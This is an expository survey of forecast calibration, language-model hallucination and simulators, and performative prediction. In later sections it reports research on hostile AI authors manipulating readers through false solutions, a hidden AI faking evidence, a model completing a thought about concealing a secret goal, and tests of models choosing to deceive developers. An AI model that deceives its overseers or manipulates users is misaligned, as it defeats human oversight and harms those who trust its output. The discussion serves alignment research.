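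These results show that calibration doesn't prove expertise. They matter less when checking a finished model, because the strategy depends on correcting one's own record, and a model with fixed parameters that never receives its earlier forecasts can't do that. A company that continually adjusts its published probabilities to repair its record could come close, and its users might gain nothing beyond the base rate. A proper score would reveal this, because an informed forecaster has higher resolution and so a lower Brier score.

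### The Weather Channel's 20%

Bickel and Kim checked about 169,000 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel published for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. Rain followed only 5.5% of the 4,930 same-day forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. In the warm half of the year, the average same-day forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high.

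Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasters' software may have caused the bias. Staff changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new description. Probabilities up to 29% all counted as dry, so the program seemed to treat them as nearly equivalent.

Nate Silver, who writes about statistics and forecasting, offers a different explanation in a passage on Econlib. He says the exaggeration is deliberate, because people blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sun as a bonus. He quotes Dr Rose of The Weather Channel, evidently the same meteorologist who explained the company's process to Bickel and Kim, as admitting that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019),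 the founder of ForecastWatch found the same "wet bias" at The Weather Channel and its competitor AccuWeather, and less of it at the government's National Weather Service.

If Silver is right, the forecasts were neither sincere nor neutral, whereas if the software was to blame, nobody chose the numbers for their effect. The calibration record is the same in both cases and shows that users should not have taken "20%" at face value. Only testimony from inside the company can show why the forecasts were miscalibrated.

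Bickel, Floehr and Kim later analysed almost 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were about 1.8 points too high on average, down from 3.4, and its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low. In *TWC Southeast*, a table drawn from the same data, rain followed 17% of the company's "20%" forecasts in the south-eastern states. Those forecasts were made one to nine days ahead, so the 17% isn't directly comparable with the same-day 5.5%.

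The National Weather Service had the larger average bias in this period, in the opposite direction. Its three-day forecasts in the warm season averaged 15.8%, while it rained 21.9% of the time. This may be partly because the agency's website didn't show a probability of 0% and rarely showed 10%, and the researchers counted a blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would.

The 2004–2006 data contain another fault, which had no motive behind it. Staff rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so these were close to pure computer output. At eight and nine days, the computer mostly gave low probabilities or 60%, and almost never 50%. Yet whatever probability the nine-day forecast gave, even 60%, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time. These forecasts had a worse Brier score than the base rate. Bickel and Kim stress that calibration need not get worse as forecasts look further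 ahead. A forecaster who knows less about next week should stay closer to the base rate, which makes the forecasts less sharp but keeps the probabilities reliable.

### How common measures reward misreporting

To compare models, developers usually reduce calibration to a single number. The standard one is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups cases by their forecast and averages the gaps between forecast and frequency:

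ECE = Σ (n_r / T) × |f_r − r|.

Here T is the number of cases, n_r is the number with forecast r, and f_r is the share of those in which the event happened.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that grouping cases by identical report can make an exactly correct forecaster look far worse calibrated than one who always reports 0.5. Suppose the true probabilities are scattered at random between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster reports each one exactly. No two reports are the same, so each group contains a single case, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Every gap between report and frequency is therefore at least 1/3, however much data there is. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 puts all the cases in one group, where the frequency is very close to 0.5, so the gap is almost zero.

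The table below shows the expected errors with 10,000 cases. The last column is for the alternative measure that Hartline and colleagues propose, which is in squared units and so on a different scale.

| Report | Expected calibration error | Two-bin error, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.48 | **24** |
| Always 0.50 | **0.004** | 25 |
| Always 0.51 | 0.010 | 125 |

Always reporting 0.51 is uninformative and slightly wrong, yet it gets a far lower expected calibration error (ECE) than reporting the truth. Hartline and colleagues prove that all other calibration measures known at the time share this weakness. Under these measures, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

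A developer who trains twenty models and keeps the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) will tend to favour coarse forecasts over informative ones, even without trying to game the metric.

The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts into bins, such as 0.50 to 0.55. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With n cases in m bins, a truthful forecaster's error from chance alone is roughly proportional to √(m/n), while a constant forecast fills one bin and has an error of about √(1/n). With 100 bins, the truthful forecaster's error is about ten times that of the constant forecast. The number of bins can also change which model looks better. When Lu and colleagues compared saved versions of an image classifier, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality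 reversed as they went from 5 bins to 2,000.

A forecaster who makes predictions one at a time has another way to cheat. Haghtalab and colleagues describe days in blocks of three. On the first day of each block rain is a coin toss, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet. A truthful forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. By chance, the frequency of rain after "50%" will differ slightly from half, which gives a small error. A strategic forecaster cancels this error by reporting 50% a second time in each block, on the dry second day if the first was wet, or on the wet third day if the first was dry. Rain then follows "50%" exactly half the time, and the ECE is zero.

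The strategic forecaster has given a false report in every block, yet looks perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalizes this strategy, with penalties in each block adding up to 0.5 for the strategic forecaster and 0.25 for the truthful one. But it can't replace a calibration measure, because it doesn't approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as data accumulate, so a score of 0.21 could come from bad forecasts or from uncertain weather.

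### Two bins and a moving boundary

Hartline and colleagues' measure gives the truth the best expected error and still approaches zero for calibrated forecasts. It chooses a boundary q at random between 0 and 1 and divides the cases into those with reports below q and those with reports at or above it. In each bin it adds up the differences between report r and outcome y, and squares the total. The measure is the average over all possible boundaries:

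two-bin error = average over q of [(Σ (r − y) below q)² + (Σ (r − y) at or above q)²] / T².

To see why it works, write each difference as (r − p) + (p − y), where p is the true probability. The first part is the forecaster's error and the second is chance. If outcomes are independent and the forecaster fixes all the reports in advance, the chance parts average out to zero and don't interact with the errors. The expected square of a bin's total is then

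(Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

Every case falls in exactly one of the two bins, so the chance terms from both bins add up to the same amount whatever the forecaster reports. The forecaster controls only the squared error, which is zero when every report is true. Standard binned measures divide by the size of each bin, so they penalise detail because chance counts for more when the reports spread over many bins.

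In the table, the true probabilities have an error of 24, only slightly below the 25 for a constant 0.50. This is the right result, because always reporting 0.50 is very nearly calibrated. A calibration measure should neither reward nor penalize the truthful forecaster for being informative, and should leave sharpness to a proper score. The constant 0.51, which is miscalibrated, now has an error about five times that of the true probabilities.

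### Forecasts made one day at a time

The proof fails if a forecaster can respond to earlier outcomes, because its errors can then offset past bad luck, as they did in the three-day blocks. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can fully fix this in sequential prediction, because one that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can't also make truthful forecasting the best strategy in every situation.

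Their simplest argument uses 20 days of rain forecasts. The chance of rain is 50% on each of the first ten days and 100% on each of the last ten. With probability 1 in 1,024, the first ten days are all dry. A truthful forecaster will then have reported 50% on ten dry days and must report 100% on the rest, which makes the record look badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps reporting 50%, the record will show rain on ten of 20 days and look perfectly calibrated. With enough days, any measure that can detect miscalibration must score the second record better. A forecaster who misreports only in this case therefore gets a better expected score than one who always tells the truth.

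This version assumes the measure ignores the order of the days. For the general case, Gokul and colleagues start from a calibrated record and change it, one day at a time, into a miscalibrated one. The expected error must rise at some step, and on that day a forecaster with the right history would gain by misreporting.

Their proof guarantees only a tiny gain from misreporting, because the gain depends on such rare histories. They also show how to build measures under which the ratio of a truthful forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows. They do this by subtracting an allowance for chance from an ordinary calibration measure and adding a small amount of squared error. The impossibility result therefore matters less in practice than the choice of measure, since common measures can reward misreporting heavily. A developer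 can avoid most of this problem by training and ranking models on a proper score and using calibration error only to diagnose their faults.

### Two studies of time-series models

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five general-purpose time-series models on six datasets, covering online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. For each quantile level from 10% to 90%, they compared the level with the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile, then averaged the gaps. This calibration error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 0.5. Most models had errors near or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where all did badly. Two older methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS, were generally worse and tended to give intervals that were too wide.

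The five models showed no general tendency towards overconfidence, unlike many models for images and text. Adler and colleagues attribute this to training on a quantile loss. But when a model had to feed its own forecasts back in to reach further ahead, its intervals were too narrow. Feeding back many randomly drawn trajectories worked better than feeding back a separate path for each quantile.

In November 2026, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reached a less favourable conclusion from 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. The two studies share several models, and their results agree when they use the same kind of measure. Their conclusions differ because one study averages more than the other.

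Suppose a model predicts the 90% quantile of demand for two days. Demand stays below it 80% of the time on the first day and 100% of the time on the second. Pooled over both days, the share is exactly 90% and the error is zero, even though each day is off by 10 points. Adler and colleagues pooled all the steps this way. The November study also measured each step separately, then applied a stricter test of whether the shares are right among forecasts with similar predicted values. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

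| Model | All steps pooled | Each step separately | Each step, by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

TiRex and Chronos-Bolt were also in the earlier study, and their pooled errors match its figure of about 5%. Sundial, which was not in that study, produced 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes, an error large enough to show up under any method of averaging.

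Errors that depend on the predicted value can matter most when the stakes are high. When the model Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, so many of the peaks were much lower than forecast. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. Both models looked well calibrated overall because they made the opposite error at the other end of the range. Errors can cancel between groups of users in the same way.

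Some of the extra error in the last column is noise, because smaller groups give less certain frequencies, the same effect that penalised the truthful forecaster under ECE. For Chronos-Bolt, chance explains roughly half of the increase from the second column to the third. But tests that allow for chance still found differences between steps in 86% of the model and dataset combinations with enough forecasts, and dependence on the predicted value in 69%. The pooled figure of 5% is correct as an average, but someone who acts on only one step or only on high forecasts should expect a larger error.

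Neither study's main measure covers the river authority's case, because both use levels from 10% to 90% and the authority's decision depends on a probability of 5%. The November study reports that its conclusions also held for more extreme levels. Both studies also check each step separately, so a model could pass and still give the builder the wrong chance of two dry days.

### What recalibration can repair

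Recalibration corrects a finished model's probabilities using its past record. Suppose outcomes have fallen below a model's 90% quantile only 80% of the time. The developer finds the quantile that 90% of outcomes fell below, perhaps the model's 96% quantile, and publishes that as the 90% quantile. Doing this at every level gives a curve that relabels all the model's quantiles without changing its parameters. On one set of daily traffic data, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes before this correction and 91% after it.

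Recalibration makes the published forecast differ from the model's own output, as The Weather Channel's editing did. If the output counts as the model's estimate, recalibration gives up some sincerity to gain calibration. For a forecaster that seems clearly worthwhile, because users need the frequencies and have no use for the raw estimate. Recalibration differs from a wet bias in that the developer adjusts forecasts towards recorded outcomes rather than audience preferences.

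The November study fitted corrections to the earliest 20% of each dataset's forecasts and tested them on the rest. A standard method reduced pooled error by 37%, error at each step by 19%, and error by predicted value by 15%. Models with large overall faults improved most: pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Sundial, TimesFM and the Chronos-T5 models, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. Error at each step did not improve for 38% of the model and dataset combinations.

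The two days of demand show why a single curve can't do more. The predicted quantile is too low on the first day and too high on the second, but relabelling moves both in the same direction. Raising them until the first day is right leaves the second at 100%, so the average error falls from 10 points to 5. Lowering them would bring the second day closer to 90% but push the first further below it. The study proves that this limit is general. After any single relabelling, the average error at each step is at least half the amount that pooling originally hid. The same reasoning applies to forecasts that are too high at the peaks and too low elsewhere. For the pollution and traffic forecasts, recalibration left the dependence on predicted value almost unchanged.

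A developer could fit a separate correction for each step or each range of predicted values, but each correction would then rest on fewer past cases and pick up more noise. Past cases also go out of date. When the researchers fitted the correction to forecasts drawn at random from the whole period, pooled error fell by 67%, compared with 37% when they used only the earliest forecasts. Someone correcting a live forecast has only past cases to work with, and should expect a reduction closer to 37%.

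## Steering a text simulator by evidence and not by command

A base language model learns to match the frequencies of its training text, so it continues a command like any other text instead of obeying it. Given "Write a short history of the Suez Canal", it is likely to produce a word limit and then a second essay question, because such sentences often come from exam papers. A user can steer the model by supplying evidence about which document it is continuing.

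### How a heading changes the probable author

Suppose that experts wrote 10% of the texts on some topic, and that a scholarly heading appears on 50% of their texts and 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 texts, experts wrote 100, of which 50 have the heading. Other people wrote 900, of which 9 have it. The probability that an expert wrote a text with the heading is therefore

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.050 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85.

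A base model need not do this calculation explicitly. But if it predicts well, about 85% of its continuations of a text with this heading will be much like an expert's, and the rest will be like someone else's.

The heading is evidence of expert writing only because experts use it more often than other writers do. If websites selling miracle cures copied it until it appeared on 10% of the non-expert texts, the same calculation would give a 36% probability that an expert wrote the text. A prompt that begins "Here is an accurate answer from a leading expert" may be weaker evidence than a plain scholarly heading, because experts rarely introduce their work that way.

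*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as sampling from the possible worlds in which the prompt's words entered the training data, so the model's continuation depends on what probably caused those words. Its example is a report that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might continue as if he were going home to his family. A model whose data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead favour an unpredictable cause, such as an earthquake.

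### The simulator view

Some researchers describe a base model as a simulator, a rule that continues any written situation much as the laws of physics carry forward any physical one. The characters in the text can have beliefs and aims that the simulator need not share. One model can write both sides of an argument, or a villain's careful plan and then its failure. On this view, it is a mistake to judge the model by one character. A wrong answer in the voice of a confused pupil is weak evidence of what the same model would write after a textbook heading.

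*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this view to chat assistants. It proposes that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Even without that later training, a prompt can produce a rough assistant. The paper cites a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that another helpful reply was the most likely continuation.

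The simulator view is a hypothesis about what training produces, and low loss doesn't prove it. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb. They find it implausible that a large model simulates only one author at a time, because what people write depends heavily on the world around them. They instead expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things only roughly.

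### Faithful imitation and truth

A perfect simulator of text isn't a reliable source of facts. If 80% of the texts on a question repeat a misconception, the simulator will repeat it 80% of the time when the user samples at random, and every time when the user always takes the most likely continuation.

Better evidence helps, within limits. Suppose experts repeat the misconception in 20% of their texts. Everyone else must then repeat it in about 87% of theirs to give 80% overall. After the scholarly heading, the rate falls to

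0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 30%.

Even if the evidence made it certain that the author was an expert, the model would repeat the misconception 20% of the time, because it would reproduce experts' errors too. A larger model with a lower loss would match these percentages more closely, so it wouldn't correct the misconception. Unless developers separate facts from claims in the training data, the loss treats a true sentence and a popular false one the same way.

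### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some calibrated models must make false statements even if their training text contains no errors to copy. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. An example is who ate what for lunch and where.

Suppose each training document reports one such fact, and half of the documents report a fact that appears in no other document. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations seen exactly once. About half of all future documents should therefore report facts that are absent from the training data.

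A model could avoid falsehoods by only repeating facts from its training data. But it would then give those facts a total probability of 100%, although they make up only half of future documents, so its probabilities would be twice as high as they should be on average. A calibrated model has to leave about half of its probability for statements it has never seen. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. In general,

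rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small corrections.

One correction shrinks as the training set grows, and the other is small when there are many more plausible falsehoods than facts. Calibration here means that statements the model generates with a given probability appear in real text with that probability on average. This differs from the usual meaning, which is that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

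The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods, is inevitable. Developers can reduce it with further training, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

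*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". It turns a text generator into a checker that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The generator's error rate must be at least twice the checker's, apart from small corrections. Birthdays are a hard case, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models that always answer "I don't know" or only recite their training text escape the bound, but they predict text poorly.

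Later work has tested the bound and clarified its limits. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one version of the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. A further assumption about how probability is spread over those statements removes this dependence. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing the share of novel facts in the training data changed the rate of falsehoods as predicted. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced falsehoods by deliberately miscalibrating models, which concentrated their probability on well-learned facts. But the relationships varied so much in strength between models that the bound can't be used as a formula for error rates.

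Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never lowers the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) proposes negative marks for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability p of being right satisfies p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p is above 75%.

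### Confidence in an answer's meaning

A base model that sometimes states falsehoods could still show how likely its answers are to be right. But it assigns probabilities to strings of words, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether models are calibrated about meanings. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. They took the most common meaning as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence.

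They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Two of the four question sets were mathematical, one at primary-school level and the other mostly at competition level. The third contained trivia, and the fourth factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier models. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

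Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and those with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Models tuned to follow instructions were often overconfident. Among three versions of the same Mistral model, the base version and one tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while one with further preference training was much worse. The first two had trained on the log score, which is proper, but preference training doesn't use a proper score.

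Reasoning before answering made calibration worse on mathematics. The base models became underconfident because their most common answer to the primary-school problems was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. If 30 of the 50 attempts agree, the measured confidence is only 60%. This is a fault in the confidence estimate and doesn't mean reasoning made the answers worse.

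Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results through the loss. Suppose a model's answers are right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its main answer in such cases would reduce the loss, so training should find that improvement if it is easy to learn. To make this change, the network must estimate how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first word. That is feasible when the answer is a capital city but hard when it requires a long calculation. As a test, they trained small add-ons to predict this distribution directly from the question. Models whose add-ons did this well were also better calibrated. Only one of the three steps in the explanation has a full proof, so the explanation depends largely on the experiments.

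This gives users a practical way to measure a base model's uncertainty, but they have to draw many answers. Suppose a model gives two answers calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40%. The more common answer is right 60% of the time, but a single random draw is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The method also depends on the training text being mostly right. For the misconception found in 80% of texts, a model would show 80% confidence in the wrong answer.

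### Choosing circumstances in which people would write the text

Hubinger and colleagues base a safety strategy on conditioning, which means steering a predictive model with evidence. To get useful research from a powerful model, they would describe circumstances in which capable people would have written it and let the model predict what those people wrote. They think training is more likely to produce a pure predictor than a system with some other chosen goal, because prediction is such a simple objective.

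Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When the heading also included "ARC Technical Report", which names an alignment research group, the model announced a full solution and outlined its contents. The new heading made a confident document more likely, but not necessarily a correct one. OpenAI had tuned this model to follow instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models.

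The experiment shows that the strategy has a general limit, because a user can supply only observations, not facts. A prompt can include a report that claims to solve a problem, or reviews that praise the report, but it can't make the solution correct. A title such as "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might also come from an April Fools' joke, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that a joke would lack, such as detailed reviews and news coverage. Developers could also label every training document with its web address and date, so that users could specify a reliable source.

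Very unusual evidence can backfire. If a prompt describes something that almost never happens, the most likely explanation may be that someone wrote the text to prompt a model, and the model may then continue by writing more of the prompt. Future dates cause a similar problem. GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. A request for research from 2050 may therefore produce fiction about 2050 as someone would write it today.

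### When the likeliest author is another AI

The main hazard Hubinger and colleagues identify is that the model may predict text written by another AI. They illustrate this with prompts asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely players were human grandmasters, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers. As AI systems improve, a request for outstanding work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author.

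The arithmetic is the same as for the scholarly heading. Suppose a powerful AI wrote 1 in 1,000 of the research texts a model might be continuing, and 1 in 10 of that AI's texts contains a complete solution to some hard problem. The table shows how the likely author of a solution, human or AI, depends on how often humans produce one.

| Share of human texts with a solution | Probability that an AI wrote the solution |
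|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

The danger is that this AI might be hostile and publish a false solution to manipulate its readers. A model that predicted its text would then pass an approximation of the manipulation on to the user. The model wouldn't need examples of such an AI in its training data or hostile aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who does their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust.

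How serious this is depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Hubinger and colleagues report that another GPT-3.5 model ended an essay on the future of AI with a line crediting "an AI writer". This suggests that AI authorship can become a likely continuation, but they acknowledge that the model's tuning may have produced that line.

### Remedies and the objections to them

One remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. Such evidence can reduce the chance that someone builds a powerful AI later, but not the chance that one already exists and has faked the evidence. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such a hidden AI, a prompt describing events with a probability of 1 in a million will make the hidden AI the more likely explanation. Training only on older text lowers the model's initial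 probability of a hidden AI, but it discards recent data and the research that depends on it.

Users could instead ask for many small pieces of research, each of which humans could plausibly produce in a short time. They would have to keep the pieces separate, because a prompt that included earlier results would describe a world where a year of work appeared overnight, which again suggests an AI author. The risk also accumulates. If each piece independently has a 1% chance of coming from a hostile AI, a user should expect an average of one such piece in every 100.

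Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach a model to predict only human authors. But missing even a few documents would weaken this effect, and a hostile AI could persuade humans to write what it wanted. Users could instead let the model predict an AI author and add evidence that its developers built it safely. To write that evidence, they would need a good idea of how to build a safe AI, which is often what they hoped to learn from the model.

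Hubinger and colleagues also consider accepting only proofs that a computer can check. They object that few of the outputs people want take this form, and that the checker may have flaws. Asking the model how to prompt it safely is a somewhat better starting point than asking for a full solution, because humans are more likely to have written such advice. The user still has to trust the author of the answer, however.

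The last option is to ask only for work that humans could plausibly have produced. The table supports this option best, since the AI's share falls from 91% to 9% when human solutions become more common. But it gives up much of what makes powerful models attractive. Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning can't safely produce work that no conceivable human society could, and that developers would need other methods for it.

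### What training text says about AI

Even when a prompt identifies the next speaker as an AI, the model still has to predict what kind of AI it is. Its evidence includes novels, news and research papers about AI going wrong. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the thought by giving its goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged this goal, and suspect the model drew on those stories.

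Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such text matters by training four 6.9-billion-parameter base models. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was harmful but tempting, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

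| Training text | Questions used to write the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | **9%** | **6%** |

The second column of results is the better test because no synthetic documents dealt with those questions. The good examples still had a large effect there, while the bad ones had none. Adding good examples also worked better than removing existing discussion of AI. But all the questions were multiple choice, so the results show which action a model predicts for an AI character, not how it would behave over a long task.

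In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results for the same kinds of documents in a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI added the documents after ordinary text training, then trained the model to reason. On questions like those Tice and colleagues used, good examples still led to better choices than bad ones, though by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document mostly gave similar results. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind gave clearly different results from adding no documents.

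The two studies don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or word fragments) of these documents and says that may have been too few. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion for each model they trained on them. OpenAI also scored its models during and after the reasoning training, so its results show how much of the effect lasted, not what the base model would have simulated.

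## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

The base models in the last section learned from text that already existed, but once people act on a model's predictions, those predictions help produce the outcomes and perhaps the next training data. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). An earlier paper with the same main title, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

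### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, with an argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. Let f(p) be the probability of an event after a forecaster has published p. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that it is still right after people react to it. At least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the event's probability jump. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the graph of f must meet the line y = p somewhere.

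More than one forecast may prove accurate once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, so the probability of a run depends on the forecast. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability. All three are equally accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

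### Why proper scores reward false forecasts

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumed that the probability of the event stays fixed whatever the forecaster reports. Suppose instead that publishing p gives the event a probability of q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. The expected Brier score is the squared error plus the uncertainty that remains:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.25 − 0.2 × (p − 0.5)².

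| Published forecast | Actual probability | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | **0.20** |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | **0.20** |

The only accurate forecast has the worst score. A report of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.09.

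The log score rules out a forecast of 0, because the event still happens a fifth of the time after that forecast. But the forecasts that score best here, about 0.165 and 0.835, are also false. After a forecast of 0.165, the event has a probability of about 0.30.

In the bank example, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then 94.6%, so the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. The score depends only on how well the forecast matches the outcome, so causing a bank run adds no penalty.

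Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can give a better score to a forecast that is not self-consistent than to one that is. For any such rule and any forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, they construct a response to the published forecast under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet a different one scores better. This holds even when the outcome probabilities always shift by less than the forecast does.

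Gneiting and Raftery's recipe for proper rules helps to explain why. If G(p) is the expected reward for truthfully reporting p, then a forecaster who publishes p expects

G(p) + G′(p) × (f(p) − p).

At a self-consistent forecast, the slope of this reward is G′(p) × f′(p). The accuracy lost through a small misreport grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from shifting the outcome grows in direct proportion to it, so the loss is negligible at first. The accurate forecast can therefore maximize the reward only where G′(p) or f′(p) is zero, or where p is 0 or 1. A zero slope doesn't guarantee a maximum, since in the table G′ is zero at 0.5, where the score is at its worst.

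The errors can be large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated cases in which the probabilities of five outcomes depended linearly on the published forecast. The forecasts with the best Brier score were an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

### What special scoring rules can achieve

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The error of the best report is at most the strength of people's response multiplied by G′/G″, where G″ is the curvature of G. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, which keeps this ratio constant. With G′(p) = e^(12p), the ratio is 1/12, so the error in the worked case is 0.6/12 = 0.05. The best report is now 0.625, and the event then has a probability of 0.575.

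But this rule penalizes a given misreport about 400 times as much when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would increase that factor to about ten trillion, and a model trained on such a rule might learn very little about the range where errors are penalized less. Every rule with this kind of guarantee has this imbalance. The designer also needs to know the most strongly the outcome could be expected to respond to the forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

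Another option is to pay forecasters a flat fee regardless of accuracy and penalize them if an audit finds that they misreported, as *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) suggests. This might work for a human consultant, but Chan doesn't see how to impose the penalty on an algorithm. The auditor would also need some independent knowledge of the true probability.

### Training that holds the outcome fixed

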